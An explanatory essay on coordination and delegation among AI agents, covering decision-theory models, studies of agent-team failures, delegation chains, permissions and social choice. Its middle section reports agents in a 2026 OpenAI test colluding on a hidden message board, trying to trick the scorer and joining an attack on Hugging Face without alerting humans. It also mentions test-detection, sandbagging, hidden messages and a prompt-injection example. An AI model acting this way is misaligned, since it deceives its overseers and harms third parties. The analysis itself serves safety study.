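### Two agents and one server

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, look after a company's only server. A watches its memory and B watches its response time. In any ten-minute period, each agent's alarm fires with probability 0.3, independently of the other's. An alarm means the server needs a restart, and one restart fixes the problem. If both agents restart the server at the same time, they cause an outage.

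The owner tells each agent to restart the server when its own alarm fires, just as he would tell a single agent. This rule never causes an outage if only one agent is running. When both are running, both alarms fire in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of periods, and the server goes down each time, even though both agents have read their alarms correctly and obeyed the owner.

More agents make this worse. If five agents follow the same rule, at least two of them restart the server together in 47% of periods, and with ten agents this happens in 85% of periods. Copies of one AI model may not act independently. If A and B watched the same signal and always reacted the same way, they would cause an outage in 30% of periods.

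The owner can solve the problem with a convention or a message:

| Rule | Periods with an outage | Periods with a fault left unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent restarts when its own alarm fires | 9% | 0% |
| Only A may restart, when its own alarm fires | 0% | 21% |
| A tells B when it is restarting, and B then holds back | 0% | 0% |

If only A may restart, a fault goes unfixed whenever B's alarm fires alone, which happens in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of periods. This convention is still better than the original rule if an outage is more than 2⅓ times as bad as an unfixed fault.

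A convention that only B may restart the server would work equally well, so even an agent that understood its owner perfectly couldn't tell from his wishes which of the two conventions the other agent was following. If each agent assumed the other was in charge, neither would restart the server, and 51% of periods would end with a fault. Somebody has to pick one convention and make sure both agents know it.

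The agents also need a rule for lost messages. Suppose 1% of messages get lost. If B takes silence as permission to restart, both agents will restart at the same time in 0.09% of periods. If B instead waits for an explicit all-clear from A, a lost message never causes an outage, but it leaves a fault unfixed in 0.21% of periods. The owner has to consider both agents together to choose between these rules.

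Critch and Krueger suggest a third option, a separate coordinator that can only exchange messages with the other systems. Here it would collect both alarms and tell exactly one agent to restart the server. That prevents collisions, but if the coordinator breaks down, the server may not get restarted.

### The mathematical model

The model that Critch and Krueger recommend for such problems, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process or *Dec-POMDP*, has the following parts:

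- a number of agents, m, and a set of possible states of the world, S;
- a set of actions for each agent, with a_i standing for the action that agent i chooses;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_m) that the world moves from state s to state s′, given what all the agents did;
- the probability O(o_1, …, o_m | a_1, …, a_m, s′) that the agents then make the observations o_1 to o_m, where agent i sees only o_i;
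- one reward, R(s, a_1, …, a_m), which all the agents share;
- a number of time steps, T.

Each agent follows a *local policy*, a rule that maps its sequence of observations so far to its next action. A solution is the combination of local policies with the largest expected total reward over the T steps. A planner can design all the policies together in advance, but once the agents start, each acts only on its own observations.

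In the server example, each agent observes whether its own alarm has fired, and its actions are to restart or wait. The shared reward could be −1 for an unfixed fault, −5 for an outage and 0 otherwise. Messages can be modeled as actions that change what another agent observes.

Because the agents share a reward, none has a motive to cheat. If they do worse than a single agent that sees everything, the loss comes from what they don't know about each other. The model therefore fits well when one owner has several loyal systems, but it assumes that every system pursues the owner's reward. Ensuring that a system does so is the unsolved problem of the single/single case.

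Critch and Krueger want a theory of coordination that also represents *norms*, meaning constraints on each agent that keep the whole group working. "Only A may restart" is a norm because it forbids B from restarting, even when that would help. They compare norms to laws and customs, which people expect each other to obey even when someone believes breaking them would serve the greater good.

### Why planning for two is so much harder

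In the early 2000s, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder these problems are than those with one agent. A fuller journal version followed in 2002. They compared three cases, each with a limited number of time steps:

- *One agent that sees the whole state.* The time needed to find the best plan grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so computers can handle large cases.
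- *One agent that sees only part of the state.* This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it probably has no polynomial-time solution. Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.
- *Two or more agents that each see part of the state.* This problem is NEXP-complete. It provably has no polynomial-time solution, and in the worst case it most likely takes doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

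A small example shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, and before each one it sees a red or green light and then chooses between two actions. If we distinguish situations by everything the agent has seen and done so far, it can face 42 of them. A planner can work backwards from the last decision, comparing the two actions in each situation and so evaluating 84 options in total.

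Now suppose there are two such agents, each with its own light. The planner can't settle A's decisions one at a time, because A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know that. B's best action depends on A in the same way. Each agent can see 14 sequences of lights, so it has 2^14 = 16,384 possible policies, and the two agents have about 268 million pairs of policies. With a fourth decision, the single agent has 340 options to evaluate, while the two agents have more than a billion billion pairs. In many problems, clever methods can skip most of these pairs, but the proof means that no method can avoid this growth in every problem unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

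Bernstein and colleagues proved this with a puzzle about tiling a large square grid, with rules about which tiles may go next to which. The environment picks two squares at random, tells A the position of one and B the position of the other, and asks each agent for a tile. The agents lose a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. Since neither agent knows which square the other received, they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. A 1,024-by-1,024 grid has over a million squares, but the environment needs only 40 random bits to pick two of them, so a problem with a short description can require a very large plan.

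This result concerns finding the best possible plan in the worst case. Some cases are easier. The server problem, for example, can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, and if agents could instantly share everything they saw at no cost, a planner could treat them as a single agent. An owner can therefore make the problem easier by paying for better communication, dividing the work so that agents rarely affect each other, or accepting a plan that is good but not the best.

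In practice, engineers often have the agents learn what to do instead of calculating a plan. They can train all the agents together and then run them separately, or let each agent learn by itself while the others are also learning. In the second approach, each agent has to adapt to others whose behavior keeps changing. For example, A may learn that restarting the server is dangerous because B usually restarts it too, while B learns the same about A, until both stop restarting it. Critch and Krueger reviewed both approaches in 2020 and found no method that worked well everywhere and no rigorous theory of how much coordination is enough.

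### How teams of language models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of failures in teams of language-model agents. In these teams, several copies of a language model take different roles, such as programmer and tester, and exchange messages as they work on one user's task. The study's first version covered 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for building such teams, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Expert annotators read the records and identified 14 kinds of failure. The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

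The 14 kinds fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares, apparently from a smaller version of the dataset with just over 200 records:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.8% | An agent ignores the limits of its task or role |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent keeps back information that another needs |
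| Checking the result | 21.3% | The team accepts faulty work |

The middle group is closest to the server example. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring such teams, lists other failures in this group, including agents that ignore input from other agents and conversations that restart and lose their context. The first and third groups also include mistakes that a single agent could make. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often teams fail. Researchers would probably find a different mix of failures in newer models.

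Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the teams by defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they worked together, but this wasn't enough. They concluded that better models wouldn't solve the whole problem either. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare the teams to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically when they are badly structured, however capable their members are. This is plausible, since a smarter A and B would still collide if nobody gave them a convention or a way to talk, though they might also invent a convention themselves.

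*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reviews an experiment with the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. Language models did well when the important facts were clearly known to everyone, but struggled more as success came to depend on working out what another player knew or intended. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or outperforms a team, at much lower cost. So an owner should first ask whether the task needs a team.

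A team can make work more reliable if its members make different mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes giving each step to several agents and using their consensus. If three agents are each independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a successor study from October 2026, classifies only communication failures. It allows one failure to have several labels because causes often interact. This is probably more realistic, but it makes it harder to tell which repair would have prevented a given failure. The study leaves out problems in runs that ended correctly and uses language models for some of the classification. Its categories come from a fixed collection of datasets and models and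 would need further testing on the agent teams that companies use.

### The message board at OpenAI

These studies cover teams that people set up on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that agents it had tried to keep apart had formed a team on their own.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are accidentally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

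These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records and could remove confidential details from the published report. The three investigators estimate that they had access to over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

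This was a single/multi arrangement, since OpenAI had delegated tasks to many operationally separate systems. It meant each agent to work alone on its own task, so the agents had no official common goal. Despite their separate tasks, they soon developed a shared goal of finding a general way to trick the scorer. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, often after others had pressed them to.

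The agents also had to solve the same kind of problem as A and B. They invented conventions under which one agent "owned" a shared file and others could call for a hold or a veto. In one case, the owner of a file went silent and the file disappeared. Because only the owner was allowed to write to the file, another agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before putting up a backup copy. The owner later returned and thanked the other agent for taking over.

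The conventions also failed in familiar ways. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. Another agent found that something had changed work it had asked everyone to leave alone. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it, because no one else was using mailboxes. Several hours later a second agent independently came up with the same idea, and this time it spread.

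METR thinks the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, but the investigators found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer. Much of what the agents did was also based on the mistaken belief that the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had found their answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents shared this false belief with each other along with their useful discoveries.

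The test differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, and about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The incident is therefore strong evidence that isolated agents can become a group that works against its owner's wishes, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

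### Why nobody raised the alarm

Having many agents doesn't guarantee that one of them will report the others' wrongdoing, so a larger group isn't necessarily safer for its owner. METR's investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them did. These agents tended to reason that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

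If 1,200 agents had each independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none of them would was about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was much smaller, or the agents weren't independent. Both are likely, since nearly all the attackers were copies of one model and could see what the others were doing. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its instructions but continued anyway, partly because its "peers" were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

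Agents did occasionally restrain each other. One asked the board for permission to email a real researcher from an account it had no right to use and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent accepted the veto. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

People at OpenAI also had chances to intervene. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Emily Forlini, Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the shared service the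 agents had been using, which erased their messages. It then restarted the tests, and new agents were leaving each other messages within about 20 hours.

OpenAI later accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that "could" ought to have been "should". The objection is reasonable, because OpenAI had intended these agents to be isolated, so any message between them was a sign that something had gone wrong. Owners who want their agents to collaborate won't have such a simple test, because they will need to distinguish useful cooperation from harmful cooperation.

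Critch and Krueger proposed research on this in 2020, and used an example with two people to show why it is difficult. Alice insists on reading each newsletter before Bob sends it out. She may doubt his judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and only want others to know that she has approved it. Someone who sees only that she reads every newsletter can't tell why.

### How much can one person watch?

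The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Mara's three assistants form three pairs, 50 agents form 1,225, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. The agents in most pairs will never affect each other, but the owner may not know the exceptions in advance.

Even reading the records is too much for one person. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often with many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if each had only one million tokens, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 30 working years.

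The agents also wrote their messages in a compressed jargon. Other agents seemed to grasp it immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks, but the human investigators often needed a lot of context to understand it. Critch and Krueger had suggested training AI systems to send each other messages that people can read, for example by occasionally having a person try to understand one and penalising the system heavily if the person can't. They warned that a system might then learn to write messages that merely satisfy the reader or that hide information in innocent-looking text.

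METR's investigators dealt with the volume by giving most of the reading to AI agents, which meant directing a second group of AI systems that they also couldn't fully check. These agents used about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive when it gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of them had lied.

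A more traditional answer is a hierarchy. Critch and Krueger compare it to a large company, where the chief executive reads short reports from a few managers and can ask for more detail. If each supervisor can watch ten others, 1,000 agents need 100 supervisors, who need ten above them, who report to one person at the top. But if each of the two levels in between notices and reports a given problem 90% of the time, the person at the top hears about only 81% of problems. A supervisor who watches ten agents may also miss what they arrange with agents elsewhere in the hierarchy, as would have happened with a message board that connected over a thousand agents.

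Critch and Krueger would prefer to have humans at most or all levels, because this preserves human skills and makes someone accountable for each part of the work. In this example, that would mean paying 111 people. Critch and Krueger warn that a company might use fewer people to move faster or avoid responsibility. AI systems could fill the middle levels more cheaply, but the owner would then depend on whatever information those systems passed on.

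OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter limits on network access during tests, more monitoring, and alerts to staff within 30 minutes, CyberScoop reported. At their average rate over the five days in July, agents would post nearly 300 messages and files in 30 minutes. A faster alert would still be a great improvement if the recipient is willing to stop the test.

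## What changes when an AI system does the delegating?

When AI systems fill the middle levels of a hierarchy, machines do most of the delegating. Critch and Krueger's taxonomy doesn't show this, because it counts only humans as delegators. If Mara gives a job to one assistant and it splits the work among three others, the taxonomy shows one person and several systems, but not that Mara instructed only one of them.

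An AI system that assigns work to other AI systems is an *orchestrator*, and a system that receives such work is a *subagent*. A subagent may hand part of its task to another system, which creates a *chain of delegation*. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind expect such chains to become much more common. In their account, the delegator hands over authority along with the task.

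A chain of delegation may end with a person. Ride-hailing companies already use software to allocate work to drivers and set their performance targets, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links this kind of management to stress and worse jobs.

### An order of flour

Suppose Mara's bakery has a stall at a street festival and needs 200 kg of flour by Thursday. She tells her AI assistant to spend at most £400, buy organic flour, and not sign up for repeat orders. The assistant acts as an orchestrator and gives the job to a purchasing subagent, which uses a wholesaler's automated ordering service.

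| Handover | Goal | Context | Permissions | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara to orchestrator | 200 kg of organic flour by Thursday, for at most £400, as a single order | Her emails and past orders, including a promise to the festival that all her bread is organic | Read the emails and orders, and spend £400 | Tell her what it bought, and ask her if it can't meet a condition |
| Orchestrator to subagent | The cheapest 200 kg of flour available by Thursday | A list of five suppliers | Spend £400 on the bakery's card | Return the price and delivery date |
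| Subagent to ordering service | 200 kg of flour, delivered to the bakery | None | Charge the card £320 | Send a confirmation |

The orchestrator leaves out "organic" because all five suppliers sell organic flour. It also leaves out the ban on repeat orders to keep the instruction short. The subagent then picks the cheapest flour, which isn't organic, and accepts the wholesaler's usual terms, which include a monthly delivery. Mara receives a message that 200 kg of flour will arrive on Thursday for £320. The message is true, but she only learns that the flour isn't organic from the label on the sacks, and that the order repeats from next month's bill.

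The ordering service works for the wholesaler, so it has no reason to check what Mara really wanted, and any condition left off the order form has no effect.

The orchestrator could prevent this by passing on all of its context, but that would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on training models to delegate parts of long research tasks, describes how a model can work within this limit by giving subtasks to separate copies and receiving only condensed results. The model has to decide when to delegate, how large each subtask should be, what context the other copy needs, and how to combine the results. Both the instructions and the results are therefore summaries, and either can leave out important details.

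### How much intent survives?

Economists studied this problem in human firms long before AI systems could delegate. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every layer and nobody repairs the losses, the fraction that survives n layers is α^n.

The arithmetic is the same as for problems reported up a hierarchy. If each layer preserves a fraction α = 0.9, then 73% survives three layers and 66% survives four. Small differences in α have large effects, since four layers preserve 96% if α is 0.99 but only 41% if α is 0.8.

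A deep hierarchy can still get more done than a shallow one. If every system directs five others, there are 625 systems in the fourth layer. With 66% of their effort going to what the owner wants, they do as much of it as 410 perfectly obedient systems. But systems that can spend money or send emails may use the rest of their effort to do things the owner would have forbidden.

Each layer may also preserve less control than the one above it. If four successive layers preserve 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%, for example, 58% of the original control remains. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which simulated a later version of Williamson's model with 3 to 11 levels, considered this possibility.

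The model also gives every part of an instruction equal weight. Mara set five conditions: the amount, the date, the price, organic flour and no repeat orders. The purchase met three of them, or 60%. But if the festival turns her away because her bread isn't organic, the flour is worth almost nothing to her that week. A condition can also be lost without harm, since the cheapest flour might have happened to be organic.

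Tomašev and colleagues use a term from research on human organisations to explain why nobody in a chain may notice such losses. A subordinate's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions he follows without thinking critically about them. They argue that a current AI system's zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Buying ordinary flour is safe, so each system passes the request along. The researchers want developers to build systems that stop when a request is safe but ambiguous and check with the delegator or a human.

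They also draw on aviation research on how a large gap in seniority can stop people communicating properly. A senior person may overestimate what a junior colleague knows and give him too little detail, as the orchestrator did with the word "organic". The junior colleague may be reluctant to question the request. A subagent trained to be agreeable and follow instructions could have the same weakness.

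### When checks break the calculation

The formula α^n assumes that whatever one layer loses stays lost, but a check can recover some of it. Suppose a checker compares each new instruction with the one before it and restores 80% of what was lost. Each layer then preserves 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 98%, and four layers preserve 92% instead of 66%.

Now suppose a single check at the end compares the result with Mara's original request and also restores 80% of what is missing. This raises the total from 66% to 93%, so one check against the original is about as good as four checks between layers. However, the final check may come after the wholesaler has delivered the flour. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think the response to a failure should depend on whether the task is reversible. A system can retry a reversible task automatically, but it should stop or call a human when an irreversible, high-stakes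 task goes wrong.

The formula also fails if the systems make the same mistakes. If every layer is a copy of one model and overlooks the same details, the loss happens only once, and four layers still preserve 90%. But another copy used as a checker will probably overlook those details too.

In human organisations, how well control passes down a hierarchy depends heavily on what managers check. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control of people's behaviour with control of their output. Control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, while control of output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. This suggests that an instruction like "200 kg by Thursday" should pass down a chain better than "be careful which suppliers you deal with". The study was about people, though,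 so we can't take a value of α for language models from it.

It also matters whether subordinates know when someone is watching. Calvo et al. showed that loss of control between levels may limit the size of a firm if employees can tell when their supervisors are monitoring them, but doesn't if they can't tell. With software, an owner can easily monitor in secret by recording every message without a subagent noticing. But Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being tested, and others in which models deliberately did badly on tests. A subagent that can tell an inspection from ordinary work may behave well only during inspections.

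The 90% figure is only an illustration. Cemri and colleagues (2025), for example, sorted the failures of agent teams into types but didn't measure what fraction of an instruction survived each handover. Researchers could measure this by writing requests with ten checkable conditions, sending them through one to four layers, and counting how many conditions the results met. If the count fell by about the same factor with each layer, Williamson's model would fit well. They would need to repeat the test with checks between layers, since companies are unlikely to run important chains without any.

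### How authority can widen

Mara let the orchestrator read her emails and spend £400. The subagent needed less authority because it only had to make one payment and didn't need her emails. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule of *privilege attenuation*, under which a system that delegates part of a task passes on only the permissions that part requires.

The orchestrator would give the subagent a *delegated credential*, a digital permit with its own limits, without sharing the card number. The permit might allow one payment of up to £400 to any of the five suppliers, and expire on Thursday. For riskier work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when a system needs it and sometimes require human approval. If a system's behaviour looked suspicious, the permits would stop working all the way down the chain.

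Such a permit would have blocked next month's card payment, although the bakery might still have owed the money. It wouldn't have blocked the purchase of ordinary flour. A credential controls what a system can do, and the limits Mara set allowed much of what she didn't want.

Authority can also grow as it moves down the chain. The subagent may still have a password from an earlier job as well as its new permit. An outsider may then trick it into misusing that access, which security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem. For example, someone with no access to the bakery's accounts could hide instructions on a supplier's website for any AI system that reads them to change the bakery's payment details. The subagent does have access, so it could make the change.

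Attenuation can fail even if every system follows the rule. Suppose the orchestrator can spend £400 and asks three subagents to buy flour, sugar and butter, giving each a limit of £400. No subagent has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they can spend £1,200. To prevent this, the three limits must add up to no more than £400, or the subagents must draw on a shared balance.

A system may also be good at a task but bad at judging who else should do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose controlling which permissions each system can grant, and having an outside verifier approve the transfer if the system can't judge the recipient well enough.

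### Whose instruction is it?

The subagent receives text from the orchestrator, suppliers' websites, and perhaps other subagents. It has to determine which of this text to obey.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a document about how they should think and behave. It describes three types of principal whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, *operators* (mostly businesses that build products with Claude) and users. An entity counts as an operator or a user because of its place in the conversation, so an AI system can be a principal too. When one Claude model directs others as subagents, it acts as the operator, the user, or both for each of them.

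Claude can instruct its subagents, but it should treat anything they send back as information, not instructions. The same applies to search results, emails and documents. If a supplier's web page contains an instruction to accept monthly deliveries, Claude should treat the instruction as a fact about the page. Claude also doesn't have to follow instructions from an AI agent that represents the wholesaler, because that agent isn't one of its principals, though Claude should be polite to the agent as long as the agent is polite too.

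These rules could let authority widen as a request is passed along. By default, Claude gives operators slightly more latitude than users. Suppose Mara is an ordinary user of a bookkeeping product, whose maker has told the orchestrator never to open new supplier accounts. If the orchestrator acts as the subagent's operator, the subagent may give Mara's request more trust than the orchestrator did. The subagent also won't have the ban in its instructions unless the orchestrator includes it. Anthropic doesn't let human operators give users more trust than the operators themselves have, and a similar rule for orchestrators would help. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to use discernment when roles are unclear, and says it will probably provide more detailed guidance for systems with several models.

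OpenAI's October Model Spec (2025) uses a "chain of command" that gives instructions different levels of authority. Its models should obey developers and users, except in specific categories where they must refuse or give a safer answer. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain of command also covers vague instructions. OpenAI wants a model working autonomously to fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. By this standard, a subagent told only to buy flour could reasonably choose the brand, but should hesitate before agreeing to a monthly contract.

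A ranking can settle a conflict between two instructions only if the model can identify the source of each. An orchestrator's summary may combine Mara's conditions with claims from a supplier's website, and the subagent then receives a single message from a trusted source. Labelling each part of the message with its origin would reduce this problem, provided the orchestrator gets the labels right.

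A model also may not always do what its developer's rules describe. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, said he couldn't claim that Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time. The article also describes a case in which the Claude model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete its task. This mistake would probably have done less harm if the model's credentials hadn't allowed it to publish software. That is a good reason to enforce important limits outside the model as well as training it to respect them.

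### When one system builds another

An orchestrator can also build the system it delegates to, for example by writing its code or training it. In the first footnote of their report, Critch and Krueger ask who is accountable then. If System A builds System B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans, did A bring this about? They leave the question open, but point out that anyone who claims a system won't bring about a catastrophe has to answer it. Otherwise a developer could truthfully call A harmless because B did all the damage.

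Their proposed research on *purpose inheritance* deals with the same problem. If A creates B, they call B, and anything B creates, a *descendant* of A. A's purpose is *heritable* to the extent that A's own actions and the combined actions of its descendants both serve it. They compare this to a company whose subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries those create, all keep to the original mission.

Critch and Krueger want to count a system as B's creator whether it planned to build B, followed someone else's plan, or produced B by accident. An accident could happen if a system searched through possible programs without restrictions and found a dangerous one. They describe this case as unlikely but theoretically useful.

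One suggested approach is to design systems that never create descendants, but this would require a precise definition of what counts as creating one. Mathematical models usually give a system fixed inputs and outputs and a clear boundary with the world, but real software can alter the computer it runs on, which blurs that boundary. A broad ban might even prevent an orchestrator from starting an ordinary subagent.

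The other approach is to show that a system can reliably pass on the purpose of protecting humanity, or that this is too difficult or risky to attempt. The drawback of finding a method for doing this is that it would probably work for a bad purpose too.

The law already has rules about chains of human delegates. In common-law countries, an agent generally needs the principal's consent, which may be implied, to appoint a subagent, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If Mara had hired a human buyer who passed the job to someone else, she could hold the buyer responsible. But an AI orchestrator has no money and Mara can't sue it, so a person or company would have to take its place. The obvious candidates are the company that supplied the orchestrator and the business that chose to use it, which in this example is Mara's own.

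### Checking the whole chain

The company-style reporting hierarchies that Critch and Krueger proposed would also create records for people to inspect. They imagine AI systems making large numbers of business deals for their users. Governments can inspect the messages that employees of human businesses send each other. Without similar records from AI systems, governments and companies would have to either give up some profit by involving more humans or risk losing control in the long run. Reports that are cheap to produce and easy to read would make that choice easier.

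However, Critch and Krueger warn that a report may be a convincing rationalisation rather than a true account of what happened. A true report can also leave out what matters. In the flour order, Mara could easily read the confirmation, but it didn't mention either of the conditions that the systems had dropped.

Their human-in-the-loop version also lets systems that are unsure send questions up the chain, where people help answer them. Critch and Krueger compare this to the way California oversees large charities. A charity with revenue of at least $2 million a year must pay an independent accountant to audit it, because the state's tax board couldn't audit them all. More charities can support more accountants, so auditing capacity grows with the number of charities. A person who saw both Mara's request and the subagent's instructions might have noticed the missing word. But the subagent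 would never have sent a question up the chain, because its instruction was clear and it had no reason to be unsure.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to monitor delegation chains in which the top system can't observe the bottom one. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, then B monitors C and sends A a signed report on C's work. A checks whether B is good at monitoring, perhaps by requiring a certificate from a third party, but doesn't check C. The signature shows who made the report, but B may still have misjudged C's work.

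Tomašev and colleagues' most useful proposal for the flour order is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If no one can, the delegator divides the task until each part has a workable test. For "organic", the test could be a valid certificate from the supplier. An orchestrator that had to write a test for each of Mara's conditions would be less likely to forget two of them. This works less well for a task such as designing an attractive logo, where Tomašev and colleagues would ask a human to judge. They also accept that contracts and checks cost money and may not be worth the trouble for small, routine tasks.

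A simple precaution would be to attach Mara's original message to every instruction within her own chain. The message is only a few dozen words long, and the subagent could have compared its order with it before paying. With longer tasks, the original request may contain private information that the subagent doesn't need, so the orchestrator would again have to decide what to leave out.

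## What changes when many people direct one AI system?

When a chain of AI systems drops one of Mara's conditions, what she wanted is still clear. But if she shares the assistant with her partners, Ben and Chloe, "do what the principal wants" may no longer specify any particular action.

Suppose an invoice arrives from the flour mill, and the partners rank three ways of dealing with it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
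|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Pay now | Pay on the due date | Withhold payment |
| Mara | Pay on the due date | Withhold payment | Pay now |
| Chloe | Withhold payment | Pay now | Pay on the due date |

If the bakery is going to pay the mill anyway, Chloe would like the discount for paying early.

The assistant could hold a vote on each pair of options. Ben and Chloe prefer paying now to paying on the due date. Ben and Mara prefer paying on the due date to withholding. Mara and Chloe prefer withholding to paying now. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the assistant holds a vote on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so the assistant can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

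### What voting can't do

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule with these properties:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks X above Y if everybody does.
- It decides between X and Y only by looking at how people rank those two.

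Arrow's theorem states that the only rules with all three properties are dictatorships, in which the group's preferences always match one particular person's. A group can still make decisions without a dictator, but its rule will lack at least one of the properties.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that pick one winner when at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes do better by lying about their preferences.

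For example, suppose the assistant asks Ben, Mara and Chloe how much cash the bakery should keep in reserve and uses the average answer. Ben wants £2,000, Mara £5,000 and Chloe £8,000, so honest answers give £5,000. If Chloe says £17,000 and the others answer honestly, the average is £8,000, the amount she wants.

The assistant could prevent this by using the middle answer. Chloe then gets £5,000 whether she says £8,000 or £17,000. This works because the options lie on a single scale and each partner prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The three ways of dealing with the invoice can't be arranged like this.

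Payments can also give people a reason to be honest. Suppose paying the mill now is worth £300 to Ben, and waiting is worth £200 to Mara. The assistant follows whoever names the higher figure, and the winner gives the loser's figure to charity. If both are honest, Ben wins and pays £200. Mara could win by claiming £400, but she would have to pay £300 for something worth £200 to her. But the rule favours partners with more money to spend.

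### Adding up what people want

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. An assistant that also knew how much each partner cared could add up their *utilities*, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each person. The economist John Harsanyi showed when this makes sense. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another. Harsanyi proved that if everyone has the same beliefs about what each plan will lead to, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

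Suppose paying now is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Mara, while waiting is worth 6 to Mara and nothing to Ben. With equal weights, the assistant pays now. If Mara's weight is twice Ben's, waiting is worth 2 × 6 = 12 against 10 for paying now, so the assistant waits. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, and the theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair or whether Ben's 10 is really more than Mara's 6.

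### When people expect different things

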